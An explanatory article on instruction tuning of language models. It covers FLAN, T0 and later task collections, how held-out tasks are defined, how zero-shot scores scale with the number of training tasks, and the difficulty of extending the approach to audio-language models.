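# Instruction tuning on many tasks: how it produces zero-shot generalisation, and why it is hard to repeat for audio and other non-text data

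## Tasks, instructions and zero-shot generalisation

Instruction tuning trains a language model to follow requests written in ordinary words. Developers take a model already trained on a very large amount of text and train it further on examples of many tasks, such as translation, summarising and answering questions about a passage. Each example starts with a sentence that describes the task. The aim is a model that can also handle kinds of request missing from those examples. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) tested this in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, using a model with 137 billion parameters and more than 60 text datasets. The tuned model, FLAN, did better than the untuned model on most of the test datasets, although each came from a kind of task left out of FLAN's training.

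Instruction tuning builds on pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting. A simple example can show how these three differ. A program must decide whether the one-word film review "Amazing." is positive or negative.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Pretraining runs the model over ordinary text and adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network, also called parameters) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. If one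 of those pages contains the review "Amazing.", the model is trained only to predict the text that follows, with no label marking the review as praise. But reviews tend to come with a star rating or a second sentence expressing the same opinion, and a model that predicts those well has learned something about what praise looks like.

Fine-tuning continues training the model on labelled examples of one task, adjusting its weights to fit them. The input might be "Amazing." and the target output "positive". Brown and colleagues say this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of such pairs. The input needs no instruction, because the resulting model only does this one task. But each new task needs a new dataset and another round of training. A large model trained on a narrow dataset can also learn accidental patterns in that dataset, so that its test score overstates its ability.

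Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user writes a text whose most likely continuation is the answer. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives an example for sentiment classification. The prompt lists the review "Subpar acting" with the sentiment "Negative", then "Beautiful film" with "Positive", then "Amazing" with the sentiment left blank. The model predicts the next token, as it did in pretraining, and whichever of the two words has the higher probability is taken as its answer.

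Brown and colleagues sorted prompts by the number of worked examples in them. A few-shot prompt has several, for GPT-3 typically 10 to 100, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens it could take in at once. A one-shot prompt has one, and a zero-shot prompt has none, only a description of the task in words. They called the underlying ability in-context learning, and deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use the term more narrowly, for cases where a model appears to learn something new. In its plainest sense, in-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. The term "zero-shot" is also used inconsistently. Wei and colleagues learned by email that GPT-3's zero-shot scores on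 two reading tests came from prompts that did contain worked examples, drawn from the same passage as the question.

### Why an instruction alone was not enough

In 2021, large models did much worse with a zero-shot prompt than with worked examples. Wei and colleagues report that on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences with two possible answers, GPT-3 scored 71.6% with no examples and 95.6% with eight. LaMDA-PT, the untuned model behind FLAN, scored 51.0% with none, about what guessing would give, and 92.3% with five. Examples also helped on factual questions, but the gains varied more. Brown and colleagues report that they raised GPT-3's score from 14.4% to 41.5% on WebQuestions and from 14.6% to 29.9% on Natural Questions, but only from 64.3% to 71.2% on TriviaQA.

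Five examples are far too few to teach a model how praise is expressed in English. LaMDA-PT must have learned most of that in pretraining, and the examples probably did little more than show it which question to answer and in what form. Zhao and colleagues have more direct evidence. They kept the two labelled reviews in their prompt but replaced the text to be classified, "Amazing", with the meaningless string "N/A". GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, so the prompt itself biased the answers. For one film-review prompt, they calculated that raising the threshold for a positive answer from 50% to 68% would bring accuracy to 94%. The model was ranking the reviews almost correctly, and the errors came from where the threshold was set.

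The zero-shot scores above also overstate how well the models would have done in everyday use, because the prompts imitated the sort of text found in pretraining data, and plain requests worked less well. When Wei and colleagues told LaMDA-PT to translate "The dog runs." into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Given such instructions, it scored near zero on most tasks that call for writing text. The line about the cat is a good continuation, and nothing in next-token training makes a model carry out a request rather than extend it.

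Worked examples avoided this problem, but someone has to find and label them, and accuracy can depend on trivial choices such as their order. Zhao and colleagues gave a smaller version of GPT-3 sets of four examples from SST-2 and found that changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Part of the gap between performance with and without examples, though, comes from unclear instructions. Brown and colleagues point out that a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash leaves the format and contents open, and that a person might also ask for an example.

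Instruction tuning combines fine-tuning with prompting. It updates the weights on labelled examples, as fine-tuning does, but each input includes an instruction describing the task, and one model handles all the tasks. For the film review, the input could be "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" together with "Amazing.", and the target "positive". The next training example might ask for a translation into Chinese. A model that always returned a film verdict would do badly on this mixture, so training favours one whose output depends on the instruction. Wei and colleagues expected the model to follow instructions for tasks outside the mixture too. At test time the user writes only the instruction, and the weights don't change.

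### What counts as an unseen task

Suppose a model trained this way labels a film review correctly. Whether that is impressive depends on what it was trained on, and "unseen" can mean at least four things.

| What is new | What the training contained | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| The example | Other reviews from the same film-review dataset, with the same question | The verdict on a review left out of training |
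| The dataset | Film reviews | The verdict on customer reviews from Yelp |
| The wording | Film reviews with the question "Is this review positive or negative?" | "Did the writer enjoy the film?" |
| The task type | Translation, summarising and other tasks, but no judging of sentiment | "Is this review positive or negative?" |

A model with ordinary fine-tuning can already handle new examples of a task it trained on, so only a new type of task tests whether it can follow an instruction for something it has not practised. Some earlier work called a task unseen if the same dataset was absent from training. Wei and colleagues were stricter. They grouped their datasets into clusters by type of task, and counted a dataset as unseen only if training included nothing from any cluster it belonged to. For example, a model tested on film reviews cannot have trained on Yelp reviews either.

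The strict rule takes a lot of training, since each cluster under test needs its own model, trained without that cluster. It also depends on how the clusters are drawn, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge is partly subjective. The rule covers only the instruction-tuning data. Pretraining text may well include film reviews next to their star ratings, so a model can already have been trained on a good deal of text relevant to an "unseen" task.

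Researchers call a task held-in if the instruction-tuning data covered it and held-out if not, but their standards differ. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) treats two large benchmarks as held-out because neither was part of the training data. One of them, MMLU, consists of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and the training data included other question-answering datasets. A good score on MMLU is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation to a new type of task than a good score under the FLAN rule.

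What counts as one task also varies between collections. Longpre and colleagues list 62 tasks for the 2021 FLAN data and 1,613 for Super-NaturalInstructions, a 2022 collection, but warn that the makers of each collection defined "task" differently. FLAN's 62 tasks are datasets, which Wei and colleagues grouped into twelve clusters, so the same material could be counted as 62 tasks or 12. Reversing examples can raise the count further. A dataset of reviews labelled positive or negative yields a second task if the model is given the label and asked to write the review. FLAN's training included such reversals, but its task count did not. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from these counts that Super-NaturalInstructions is 26 times as varied as FLAN. Comparisons within a single collection are more reliable because the unit stays the same.

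### Language models that take in sound

The film review could also be spoken instead of written. If someone says "Amazing" in a flat, sarcastic voice, the verdict is negative, but the transcript is the same as for sincere praise. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives sarcasm as a case where the words alone can mislead. What a voice conveys besides words, such as emotion, age or accent, is called paralinguistic information.

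An audio-language model, which takes in sound as well as text, usually has three parts. The encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Sound Go?*, note that most of these models use an encoder trained for speech recognition, typically OpenAI's Whisper. The projector, also called an adapter, maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for its own tokens. It often shortens the sequence too; Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Is All You Need*, reduce it to between 6.25 and 12.5 vectors per second of sound. The language model takes these vectors together with the written instruction and produces the answer as text. The encoder and the language model are already trained, and developers often freeze one or both so that further training does not change their weights. The encoder usually stays frozen. The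 projector starts from random values, and training it alone at first can protect the other two parts, because noise from an unfinished projector could disrupt what they have already learned (*FireRedAudio*, 2026). Developers differ most in how they treat the language model. Zhou and colleagues freeze it entirely. *SALMONN* (2023) adds a small set of trainable weights to it; these and the projector's weights total about 33 million, or 0.24% of the whole system. In *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), the language model is trained further, and only the encoder stays frozen throughout.

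Instruction tuning works on the same principle with such a model. Each training example now consists of a recording, an instruction and a target answer. Arora and colleagues report that speech models trained on diverse data of this form can perform some tasks that the data did not include, but such diverse data is hard to get. Worked examples are also less useful as an alternative than they were for text. In *SALMONN-2*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that in-context learning from audio examples did not emerge from standard instruction tuning and needed targeted training, though they studied this only for the recognition of rare words and names.

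Zhou and colleagues argue that a model tuned on a fixed list of tasks generalises only within the range that list covers. Stated without qualification, this conflicts with FLAN's improvement on types of task outside its list. But FLAN could draw on dozens of text datasets. If a model's generality comes from the breadth of its training tasks, it may be harder to achieve in a medium where few tasks have labelled data.

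## How FLAN turns labelled datasets into instructions and tests on unseen tasks

By 2021, researchers had published many labelled text datasets, each built for a single task. Wei and colleagues drew on these for FLAN because creating as many tasks from scratch would have taken too many resources. Earlier that year, Mishra and colleagues had already tried instruction tuning, with worked examples included, on BART, a model about a thousandth of FLAN's size. Longpre and colleagues nevertheless credit FLAN with introducing the technique. In *Introducing FLAN*, Bosma and Wei (2021) claim only that, to their knowledge, they were the first to apply it at scale and show that it improves generalisation.

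FLAN groups the 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. The largest, summarising, has eleven datasets. Others cover translation, sentiment, reading comprehension (questions about a given passage) and closed-book question answering (questions with no passage). A miscellaneous cluster includes mathematics problems and judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical. Natural language inference, with seven datasets, is a useful cluster to follow through the procedure because GPT-3 had done poorly on it.

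### From a labelled example to a finished prompt

In natural language inference, or entailment, the model reads one text, the premise, and decides whether a second text, the hypothesis, follows from it. CommitmentBank (CB) is a small dataset for this task. The table shows how one of its records became a FLAN prompt.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise | A transcript in which a speaker describes riding an exercise bike and ends, "I can't say that I really enjoy it" |
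| Hypothesis | "she really enjoys it" |
| Label | The hypothesis is false, given the premise |
| Question | "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that 'she really enjoys it'?" |
| Answer choices | The word OPTIONS, then a list: "Yes", "No", "It's impossible to say" |
| Target | "No" |

The premise, hypothesis and label come from the dataset. Wei and colleagues added a word for each label and a template, which is a sentence pattern with a slot for the hypothesis. Software fills the slot and joins the premise, question and answer choices into one input. Training then makes the model more likely to output "No".

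FLAN uses ten handwritten templates for each dataset, typically one sentence long, and picks one at random for each example. Templates are specific to a dataset rather than shared across a cluster, because a question about "this movie review" doesn't quite fit a Yelp review. Up to three of the ten reverse the task, for instance by asking the model to write a negative movie review.

Earlier models used quite different prompts for the same dataset. T5, the Google model introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), received little more than a tag, "cb hypothesis:", at the start of each CB input. This tag is meaningless to a model that has not trained on the dataset. GPT-3's prompt put "question:" before the hypothesis and ended with "true, false, or neither? answer:", to imitate text that might have appeared in its pretraining data.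 FLAN's wording is closer to what one would say to a person doing the task.

### Why the prompt lists the possible answers

The list of answer choices fixes a flaw in rank classification, the usual practice of choosing whichever of a few fixed answers has the highest probability. A model can split its probability for one answer among several wordings. Suppose it gives 25% to "yes", 20% to "definitely", 15% to "correct", 30% to "no" and 10% to "not really". The affirmative answers total 60%, but comparing only "yes" and "no" would select "no".

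Listing the choices in the prompt gives the model the exact words it should use, and training on many such lists trains it to answer with them. Tasks that call for free text, such as translation, need no list. *PromptSource* (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which describes a tool for writing prompts collaboratively, later reported that prompts without the valid answers tended to do worse in early experiments than prompts that listed them.

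### Mixing the datasets and training the model

Some of the translation datasets have more than ten million examples, while CB has 250. Sampling in proportion to dataset size would make almost all of the training examples translation, but sampling equally from every dataset would repeat CB's few examples over and over.

Wei and colleagues first kept at most 30,000 examples from each dataset. They then used a mixing rule from the T5 paper, which samples in proportion to size but ignores any size above a limit. With FLAN's limit of 3,000, a dataset i with nᵢ examples receives this share of the training mixture:

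weightᵢ = min(nᵢ, 3000) / Σⱼ min(nⱼ, 3000)

In a mixture of three datasets with 500, 3,000 and 30,000 examples, the rule counts the largest as 3,000. The total is then 6,500, and the datasets' shares are 7.7%, 46.2% and 46.2%. Without the limit, the shares would be 1.5%, 9.0% and 89.6%. With it, the software draws each example in the largest dataset a tenth as often as each example in the other two.

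The best limit has to be found by experiment. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* reports results for limits between 65,536 and 524,288, and none was best on every benchmark. FLAN's limit of 3,000 is far lower. Every dataset with at least that many examples has the same weight, which brings the mixture closer to equal shares.

Wei and colleagues instruction-tuned LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter model that Google had pretrained on more than two trillion tokens of web pages, computer code, dialogue and Wikipedia, about 90% of them in English. Instruction tuning took 30,000 weight updates, less than 2% of the number of pretraining steps. Inputs could be up to 1,024 tokens long and outputs up to 256. The average input in most of the summarisation datasets is longer than the input limit, so they trained the model on summarisation but did not test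 it on that task.

### Removing a whole cluster before each test

For the test on CB, FLAN was trained without any of the seven inference datasets because, as Bosma and Wei explain, datasets of the same type can be too similar. The sample prompts that Wei and colleagues print for CB, ANLI and RTE all use the same question, "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that", followed by the hypothesis. If only CB had been removed, the model would still have trained on CB's question word for word.

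To test FLAN on unseen inference tasks, the researchers left the whole cluster of inference datasets out of training. They trained a separate model for each cluster they tested, so "FLAN" refers to a set of models, and its inference and translation scores come from different ones.

For some tests they dropped related clusters too:

- When inference was under test, they also removed paraphrase detection, in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same. They did the reverse when testing paraphrase detection. Two sentences that mean the same also follow from each other, so the tasks overlap.
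- One cluster combines reading comprehension with commonsense reasoning. For a test on it, they removed the separate reading-comprehension and commonsense clusters, and they removed the combined cluster for tests on either of those.

Some overlap still remained between the training and test tasks. When inference was under test, the training data included the reading comprehension cluster, which contains BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. One of BoolQ's FLAN prompts presents a passage on Canadian citizenship, begins the question with "Can we conclude that", and lists the options "no" and "yes", which makes it very close to the CB prompt above. The inference scores are still good evidence of transfer across clusters, but the model had been trained on questions of much the same form.

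The model could also have seen test material during pretraining. Wei and colleagues searched the pretraining text for passages shared with their test sets and found almost complete overlap for the first two of ANLI's three rounds. Nearly all of the shared text was in the premises, which come from Wikipedia, and knowing a premise does not reveal whether a new hypothesis follows from it. Across the test sets, they found no evidence that overlap had substantially raised the scores.

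### Results against GPT-3 and the untuned model

Wei and colleagues compared FLAN with the somewhat larger GPT-3 and with LaMDA-PT. They gave LaMDA-PT the GPT-3 prompts because it could not handle plain instructions. The table shows eight of the 25 test datasets. Each FLAN score is an average over all the templates for that dataset, which is a fair estimate of the score a user would get with an ordinary instruction.

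| Dataset | Type of task | LaMDA-PT, zero-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 3 | Inference | 39.3 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 47.0 |
| CB | Inference | 42.9 | 46.4 | 82.1 | 64.1 |
| BoolQ | Reading comprehension | 81.0 | 60.5 | 77.5 | 80.2 |
| OpenbookQA | Reading comprehension | 41.8 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 77.4 |
| Natural Questions | Closed-book questions | 3.2 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 18.6 |
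| Romanian to English | Translation | 9.7 | 19.9 | 39.5 | 36.8 |
| StoryCloze | Commonsense | 79.5 | 83.2 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense | 57.0 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 56.4 |

The translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. Random guessing would score 33.3% on ANLI and CB.

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of the 25 datasets. The count was originally 19, but it rose when Wei and colleagues reran the TriviaQA test on the same questions that GPT-3 had answered. The 20 wins rely on the best template for each dataset, chosen using some labelled examples, so they are not strictly zero-shot. With scores averaged over templates, FLAN still won on 19. It also beat GPT-3's few-shot scores on ten datasets, again with the best templates.

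FLAN was built on a different pretrained model, LaMDA-PT, so its wins over GPT-3 are not always due to instruction tuning. On BoolQ, FLAN beats zero-shot GPT-3 by almost 20 points, but LaMDA-PT already scored 81.0%, and tuning did not improve on that. Comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT is a more direct test of instruction tuning, and it shows large gains on translation, OpenbookQA and most of the inference datasets.

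FLAN was still sensitive to prompt wording on some datasets. On CB, accuracy averaged 64.1% over the ten templates, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points, and the best template reached 83.9%. CB's test set has only 56 items, so a few answers can shift the score a lot. Adding worked examples to the prompt still helped. With seven, FLAN's average on CB rose to 82.6% and the standard deviation fell to 4.4 points. Models fine-tuned on a single dataset usually scored higher than FLAN. On RTE, T5 reached 92.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with FLAN's 78.3%.

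FLAN failed at some simple requests, such as returning the second word of a sentence. When told to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead of answering it.

### The tasks that did not improve

All five datasets on which FLAN failed to beat zero-shot GPT-3 come from a group of seven that test commonsense reasoning or coreference, which means working out what a pronoun or other expression refers to. FLAN improved on LaMDA-PT for only three of the seven. Its average score rose by 12.7 points on StoryCloze, but by only 0.6 on PIQA and 0.6 on COPA, a test of 100 questions. Scores fell by a point or less on HellaSwag, Winogrande and WSC273, and from 87.8% to 67.8% on ReCoRD.

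Wei and colleagues explain this by the form of the tasks. A HellaSwag item is an unfinished paragraph with four possible continuations, and pretraining already teaches a model to choose the most likely one. They say the same of PIQA, ReCoRD, WSC273 and Winogrande. An instruction adds little when the text itself shows what should come next, so a model gains little from being trained to use instructions. Listing the answer choices lowered scores on these five tasks, and the reported figures come from rank classification without a list.

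This explanation fits the scores that hardly moved. It is less convincing for ReCoRD, since a redundant instruction should not lower the score by 20 points. It also doesn't fit StoryCloze well, where the model picks the ending of a short story. That task looks just as much like ordinary text prediction, yet it had the largest gain in the group.

### Training without the instructions

To test whether FLAN's gains came simply from training on many tasks, regardless of how they were worded, Wei and colleagues repeated the training without instructions. One version used only inputs and outputs. The other put the task and dataset name before each input, as in "[Translation: WMT'14 to French] The dog runs". The table gives the average scores on unseen clusters.

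| Form of the training inputs | Form of the test inputs | Inference | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Input only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset name | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

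Without any description of the task, the average fell by 18 points. LaMDA-PT's zero-shot scores on the same datasets, with GPT-3's prompts, average about 38. So training on many tasks with bare inputs brought no overall gain, though the difference in prompts makes this a rough comparison. A bare input such as "The dog runs" could be a sentence to translate, continue or check for grammar, and a model trained this way has to guess which from the text alone.

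Dataset names recovered roughly half of the loss. Words in them such as "Translation" and "French" already give much of the information an instruction would. On inference, using names at both training and test scored 60.2, compared with 56.2 for full instructions. CB accounts for all of that difference, and on the other four inference datasets both methods averaged about 54. Instructions did clearly better on the other three clusters, especially on closed-book questions, where they led by more than ten points.

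### T0: a smaller model and prompts from many writers

A second team reached a similar result at almost the same time. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) describes T0, a model from the open research project BigScience. T0 has 11 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as FLAN, and started from a version of T5. It is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network processes the input and another generates the output. LaMDA-PT and GPT-3 have only a decoder, which processes input and output as one continuous text.

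Thirty-six people at 24 institutions answered an open call to researchers for prompts. The collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, and T0 used some of them. Contributors wrote the prompts in PromptSource as templates with named slots, such as "If {{premise}} is true, is it also true that {{hypothesis}}?" Nayak and colleagues encouraged them to write at least five to ten varied prompts per dataset. Other contributors reviewed each prompt, which had to make the task clear to an adult with no specialist knowledge. Some prompts were livelier than FLAN's single sentences. In one for spotting duplicate questions, the writer poses as a Quora administrator who wonders whether to merge two posts.

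Webson and colleagues trained one main model, T0, and held out four types of task from its training at once: inference, coreference, sentence completion and word-sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). T0's median score over all prompts matched or beat GPT-3's zero-shot score on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. T0 did better than FLAN on CB and RTE, about equally well on StoryCloze and COPA, and worse on ANLI and Winogrande.

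The two teams disagreed about which tasks were too similar to inference to include in training. Webson and colleagues kept paraphrase detection in the training data. They argued that paraphrases must entail each other, while inference requires entailment in only one direction. When one of them checked ANLI and RTE by hand, almost none of the entailed hypotheses were paraphrases. They held out sentence completion because they considered it closer to inference. Neither team's choice is obviously wrong, and each affects how new the inference test was.

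Webson and colleagues also used T0's two exceptions, HellaSwag and Winogrande, to test the FLAN paper's explanation for FLAN's failures. They ran T0 on both datasets again without instructions. Its score on HellaSwag rose from 33.7% to 57.9%, about the same as FLAN's, but its score on Winogrande barely changed. Instructions can therefore greatly lower a model's score on a completion task, but this explains only one of T0's two failures.

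The teams disagree about the value of many prompts per dataset. Wei and colleagues had expected ten templates to keep the model from fixing on one wording, but using one, four or ten made little difference with one dataset per cluster and none with four. Webson and colleagues found that a single prompt per dataset produced most of the gain on several held-out datasets, but that more prompts helped further. Going from one prompt to an average of 5.7 raised the median on 8 of 11 datasets and made the model less sensitive to wording on 7. On CB, the median rose from 50.9% to 64.3%, then to 78.6% when they added prompts that alter the original task. Webson and colleagues suspect that their prompts helped because they were more varied than FLAN's. Wei and colleagues suggest that a very large model may not easily overfit to a single task. We can't tell from these results which explanation is right,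 because the two models differ in both size and prompts.

Results for smaller models also conflict. Instruction tuning lowered the scores of an 8-billion-parameter version of FLAN on unseen tasks, but Webson and colleagues saw an improvement in a version of T0 with only 3 billion parameters. The improvement was uneven, as this T0 scored 85.1% on StoryCloze, where guessing gives 50%, but did no better than guessing on ANLI and Winogrande.

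Webson and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the conflict: the variety of their prompts, and T5's pretraining, which mainly involved filling in words removed from a text. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) supports the second. It compared models with different architectures and pretraining methods before and after tuning them on T0's training data. Decoder-only models trained to predict the next token did best before tuning, and encoder-decoder models trained to fill in missing words did best after it. The starting points may matter too. Before tuning, even the 11-billion-parameter version of T0's base model was close to guessing on most of the held-out datasets, so almost anything it learned about following a prompt could raise its score.

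## What happens as the number of training tasks grows

FLAN and T0 were each trained on a few dozen datasets, while later collections contain well over a thousand tasks. Several teams have measured the effect of adding tasks by training the same pretrained model on smaller and larger sets. In each of these studies, scores on new tasks rose with the number of training tasks, but each further gain required many more tasks than the last. The number of tasks in a collection also poorly predicted how useful it was.

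### From one cluster to seven

Wei and colleagues set aside three of FLAN's twelve task clusters as tests: inference, closed-book questions and commonsense reasoning. They dropped two more for being too similar to the tests. They then trained a series of models on the remaining seven, starting with the cluster that had the most datasets and adding the next largest each time. The average score on the test clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, which added very little. The score showed no sign of levelling off at seven clusters, so more might have raised it further.

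Wei and colleagues added the clusters in only one order, so, as they point out, the experiment can't rank the clusters by how much they help. Sentiment analysis might have helped more if it had been added first. Each new cluster also added several datasets, so the rise could come from new types of task or just from more datasets. A second experiment kept all seven clusters and changed the number of datasets in each. Going from one dataset per cluster to four, or to all of them if the cluster had fewer, improved the average by almost 10%, so more datasets of a familiar type also help.

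The benefit also depended on model size. Wei and colleagues tuned five versions of LaMDA-PT, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters, on the roughly 40 datasets in the seven clusters. The versions with 68 and 137 billion parameters improved a lot on the test clusters, while those with 8 billion or fewer got worse. They suggest that learning 40 tasks may use up all of a small model's capacity, whereas a large model has enough left to learn to follow instructions in general. If that is right, a small model should do worse still with hundreds of tasks.

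### More tasks or more examples

In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) used a much larger collection of about 1,600 tasks, of 76 types, contributed by 88 people. They reserved twelve types for testing and removed any training task built from the same dataset as a test task, which left 757 English tasks for training and 119 for testing. Their model, Tk-Instruct, is a version of T5, and they ran most of the scaling experiments at 3 billion parameters.

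The scores are in ROUGE-L, which measures how much the wording of an answer overlaps with a reference answer. On this test, copying the answer from a worked example in the prompt scores 28.5, and an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained directly on the test tasks scores 74.3. The prompts contained a definition of the task and two worked examples, so the results are few-shot. When the training and test prompts contained only the definition, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.0 instead of 54.3.

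Wang and colleagues varied three things in turn:

- **The number of tasks.** They trained on random samples of the 757. The score rose in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tasks, and it was still rising at 757.
- **The number of examples per task.** The score stopped improving at 64. More examples only made training longer and, Wang and colleagues warn, risked overfitting to the training tasks.
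- **The size of the model.** Across five sizes of T5, the score also rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

The tasks in this collection have 3,106 examples on average, so 64 per task is about 2% of what was available. Across all 757 tasks, that is about 48,000 examples, whereas FLAN kept up to 30,000 from a single dataset. The early levelling off makes sense if T5 already had most of the necessary skills from pretraining, though the experiment doesn't test that directly.

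More tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5-large, one size below the 3-billion-parameter version, scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks. The larger model scored 48.4 after training on 128 tasks, about a sixth as many.

### The price of each further gain

When growth is log-linear, the score rises by the same amount each time the number of tasks doubles:

score = a + b · log₂(number of tasks)

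The 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct scored 48.4 with 128 training tasks and 54.3 with 757, a gain of 5.9 points over about 2.56 doublings, so b is roughly 2.3 points per doubling.

Doubling the collection from 128 tasks to 256 adds 2.3 points, as does doubling it from 757 to 1,514, but the first takes 128 new tasks and the second takes 757. Gaining one point takes about 45 new tasks when starting from 128 and about 270 when starting from 757. Gaining ten points when starting from 757 would take a total of roughly 15,000 tasks, assuming the trend continued that far.

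If every task takes the same work to build, the work needed to gain another point therefore grows in proportion to the size of the collection. A small collection takes little work to double, since a field with ten tasks needs only ten more.

### From 8 tasks to about 1,800

Longpre and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger pool of tasks, the Flan Collection, which combines the 2021 FLAN data, the T0 prompts and Super-NaturalInstructions with further data for reasoning, dialogue and programming. They trained five sizes of T5, from Small to the 11-billion-parameter XXL, on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the full set of about 1,800. Every subset included the same eight question-answering and inference datasets, so they could also measure how well a model kept its performance on tasks it had trained on.

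Scores on held-in tasks, which the models had trained on, peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined a little. Larger models peaked later and lost less. Scores on held-out tasks, which were not in the training set, kept rising with the logarithm of the number of training tasks. These were measured on MMLU, where every model except T5-Small did best with the full set.

These results are hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' explanation for the failure of small models, which was that learning 40 tasks filled the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters. T5-Base has well under a billion parameters, yet its MMLU score kept rising up to about 1,800 tasks. As with T0, T5's architecture and pretraining may explain some of the conflict.

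A more comparable case is *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which tuned Meta's OPT models. Like LaMDA-PT, these are decoder-only models. Instruction tuning on about 1,500 tasks raised the average zero-shot score of the 1.3-billion-parameter version from 54.4% to 56.9% over 14 datasets. A small decoder-only model can therefore benefit from a large number of tasks, but all of the gain here came from two inference datasets, CB and RTE. Scores on the other twelve fell slightly on average.

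### New categories and familiar ones

Iyer and colleagues pooled the tasks from eight existing collections and sorted them into more than 100 categories. They tested the 30-billion-parameter OPT on tasks from categories absent from training, new tasks from categories included in training, and new examples of the training tasks. Each larger training set contained the smaller ones. Every run lasted 2,000 steps, so models trained on more tasks did not train for longer.

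The table averages their zero-shot scores over the categories of each kind. Most of the scores are ROUGE-L and some are accuracies, so changes in the averages are more informative than their absolute values.

| Training tasks | New categories | New tasks, familiar categories | Training tasks, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.4 | 14.9 | 44.0 |
| 64 | 40.0 | 21.1 | 45.1 |
| 256 | 46.1 | 26.9 | 44.4 |
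| 1,024 | 53.5 | 37.1 | 44.9 |
| 1,531 | 54.5 | 37.3 | 44.2 |

For new categories, the first six doublings of the task count added about 3.2 points each, which fits the log-linear pattern. The last step added 507 tasks but only one point. Scores on the training tasks hardly changed, whereas Longpre and colleagues saw a decline.

Progress in individual categories was much less even than the smooth average suggests. On questions about cause and effect, the score rose from 21.2 to 51.2 between 64 and 256 training tasks. Scores on word analogies went up and down between 8 and 16. Grammar correction started at 70.5 with only 16 training tasks, probably because copying the faulty sentence unchanged earns a high ROUGE-L score. Among the familiar categories, the reasoning score fell slightly, from 4.5 to 2.6.

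Adding training tasks helped less when the prompt contained five worked examples. The average for new categories rose 11 points, from 61.3 with 16 training tasks to 72.7 with 1,024, compared with a 19-point rise in the zero-shot test. The five-example average fell to 70.7 with the full set of tasks.

Iyer and colleagues also varied the number of training categories, from the four largest to all 93. The zero-shot average for new categories was 52.4 with four training categories and 54.5 with 93, with a dip in between. This is a smaller gain than one might expect from the FLAN result. They give as a likely reason for the mixed results that the four largest categories already contained 673 tasks. But training on those tasks worked about as well as one would expect, from the table above, for 673 tasks picked at random. Variety within a broad category such as question answering may therefore help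 as much as adding categories.

### Collections with more tasks and lower scores

In most of these experiments, the smaller training set was a random sample of the larger one, so adding tasks added variety in the same proportions. This isn't guaranteed when comparing different collections. Longpre and colleagues tuned T5-XL, the 3-billion-parameter version of T5, on several collections and on versions of their own collection with one component removed. They tested the resulting models on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which PaLM, an earlier Google model, had done worse than people.

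| Training data for T5-XL | Tasks | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, zero-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | over 1,500 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 10.4 | 15.6 |
| FLAN data from 2021 | 62 | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| Flan Collection | about 1,800 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |
| Flan Collection without reversed tasks | | 41.7 | 41.2 | 18.4 | 24.2 |
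| Flan Collection without balancing | | 45.4 | 45.8 | 15.1 | 24.3 |
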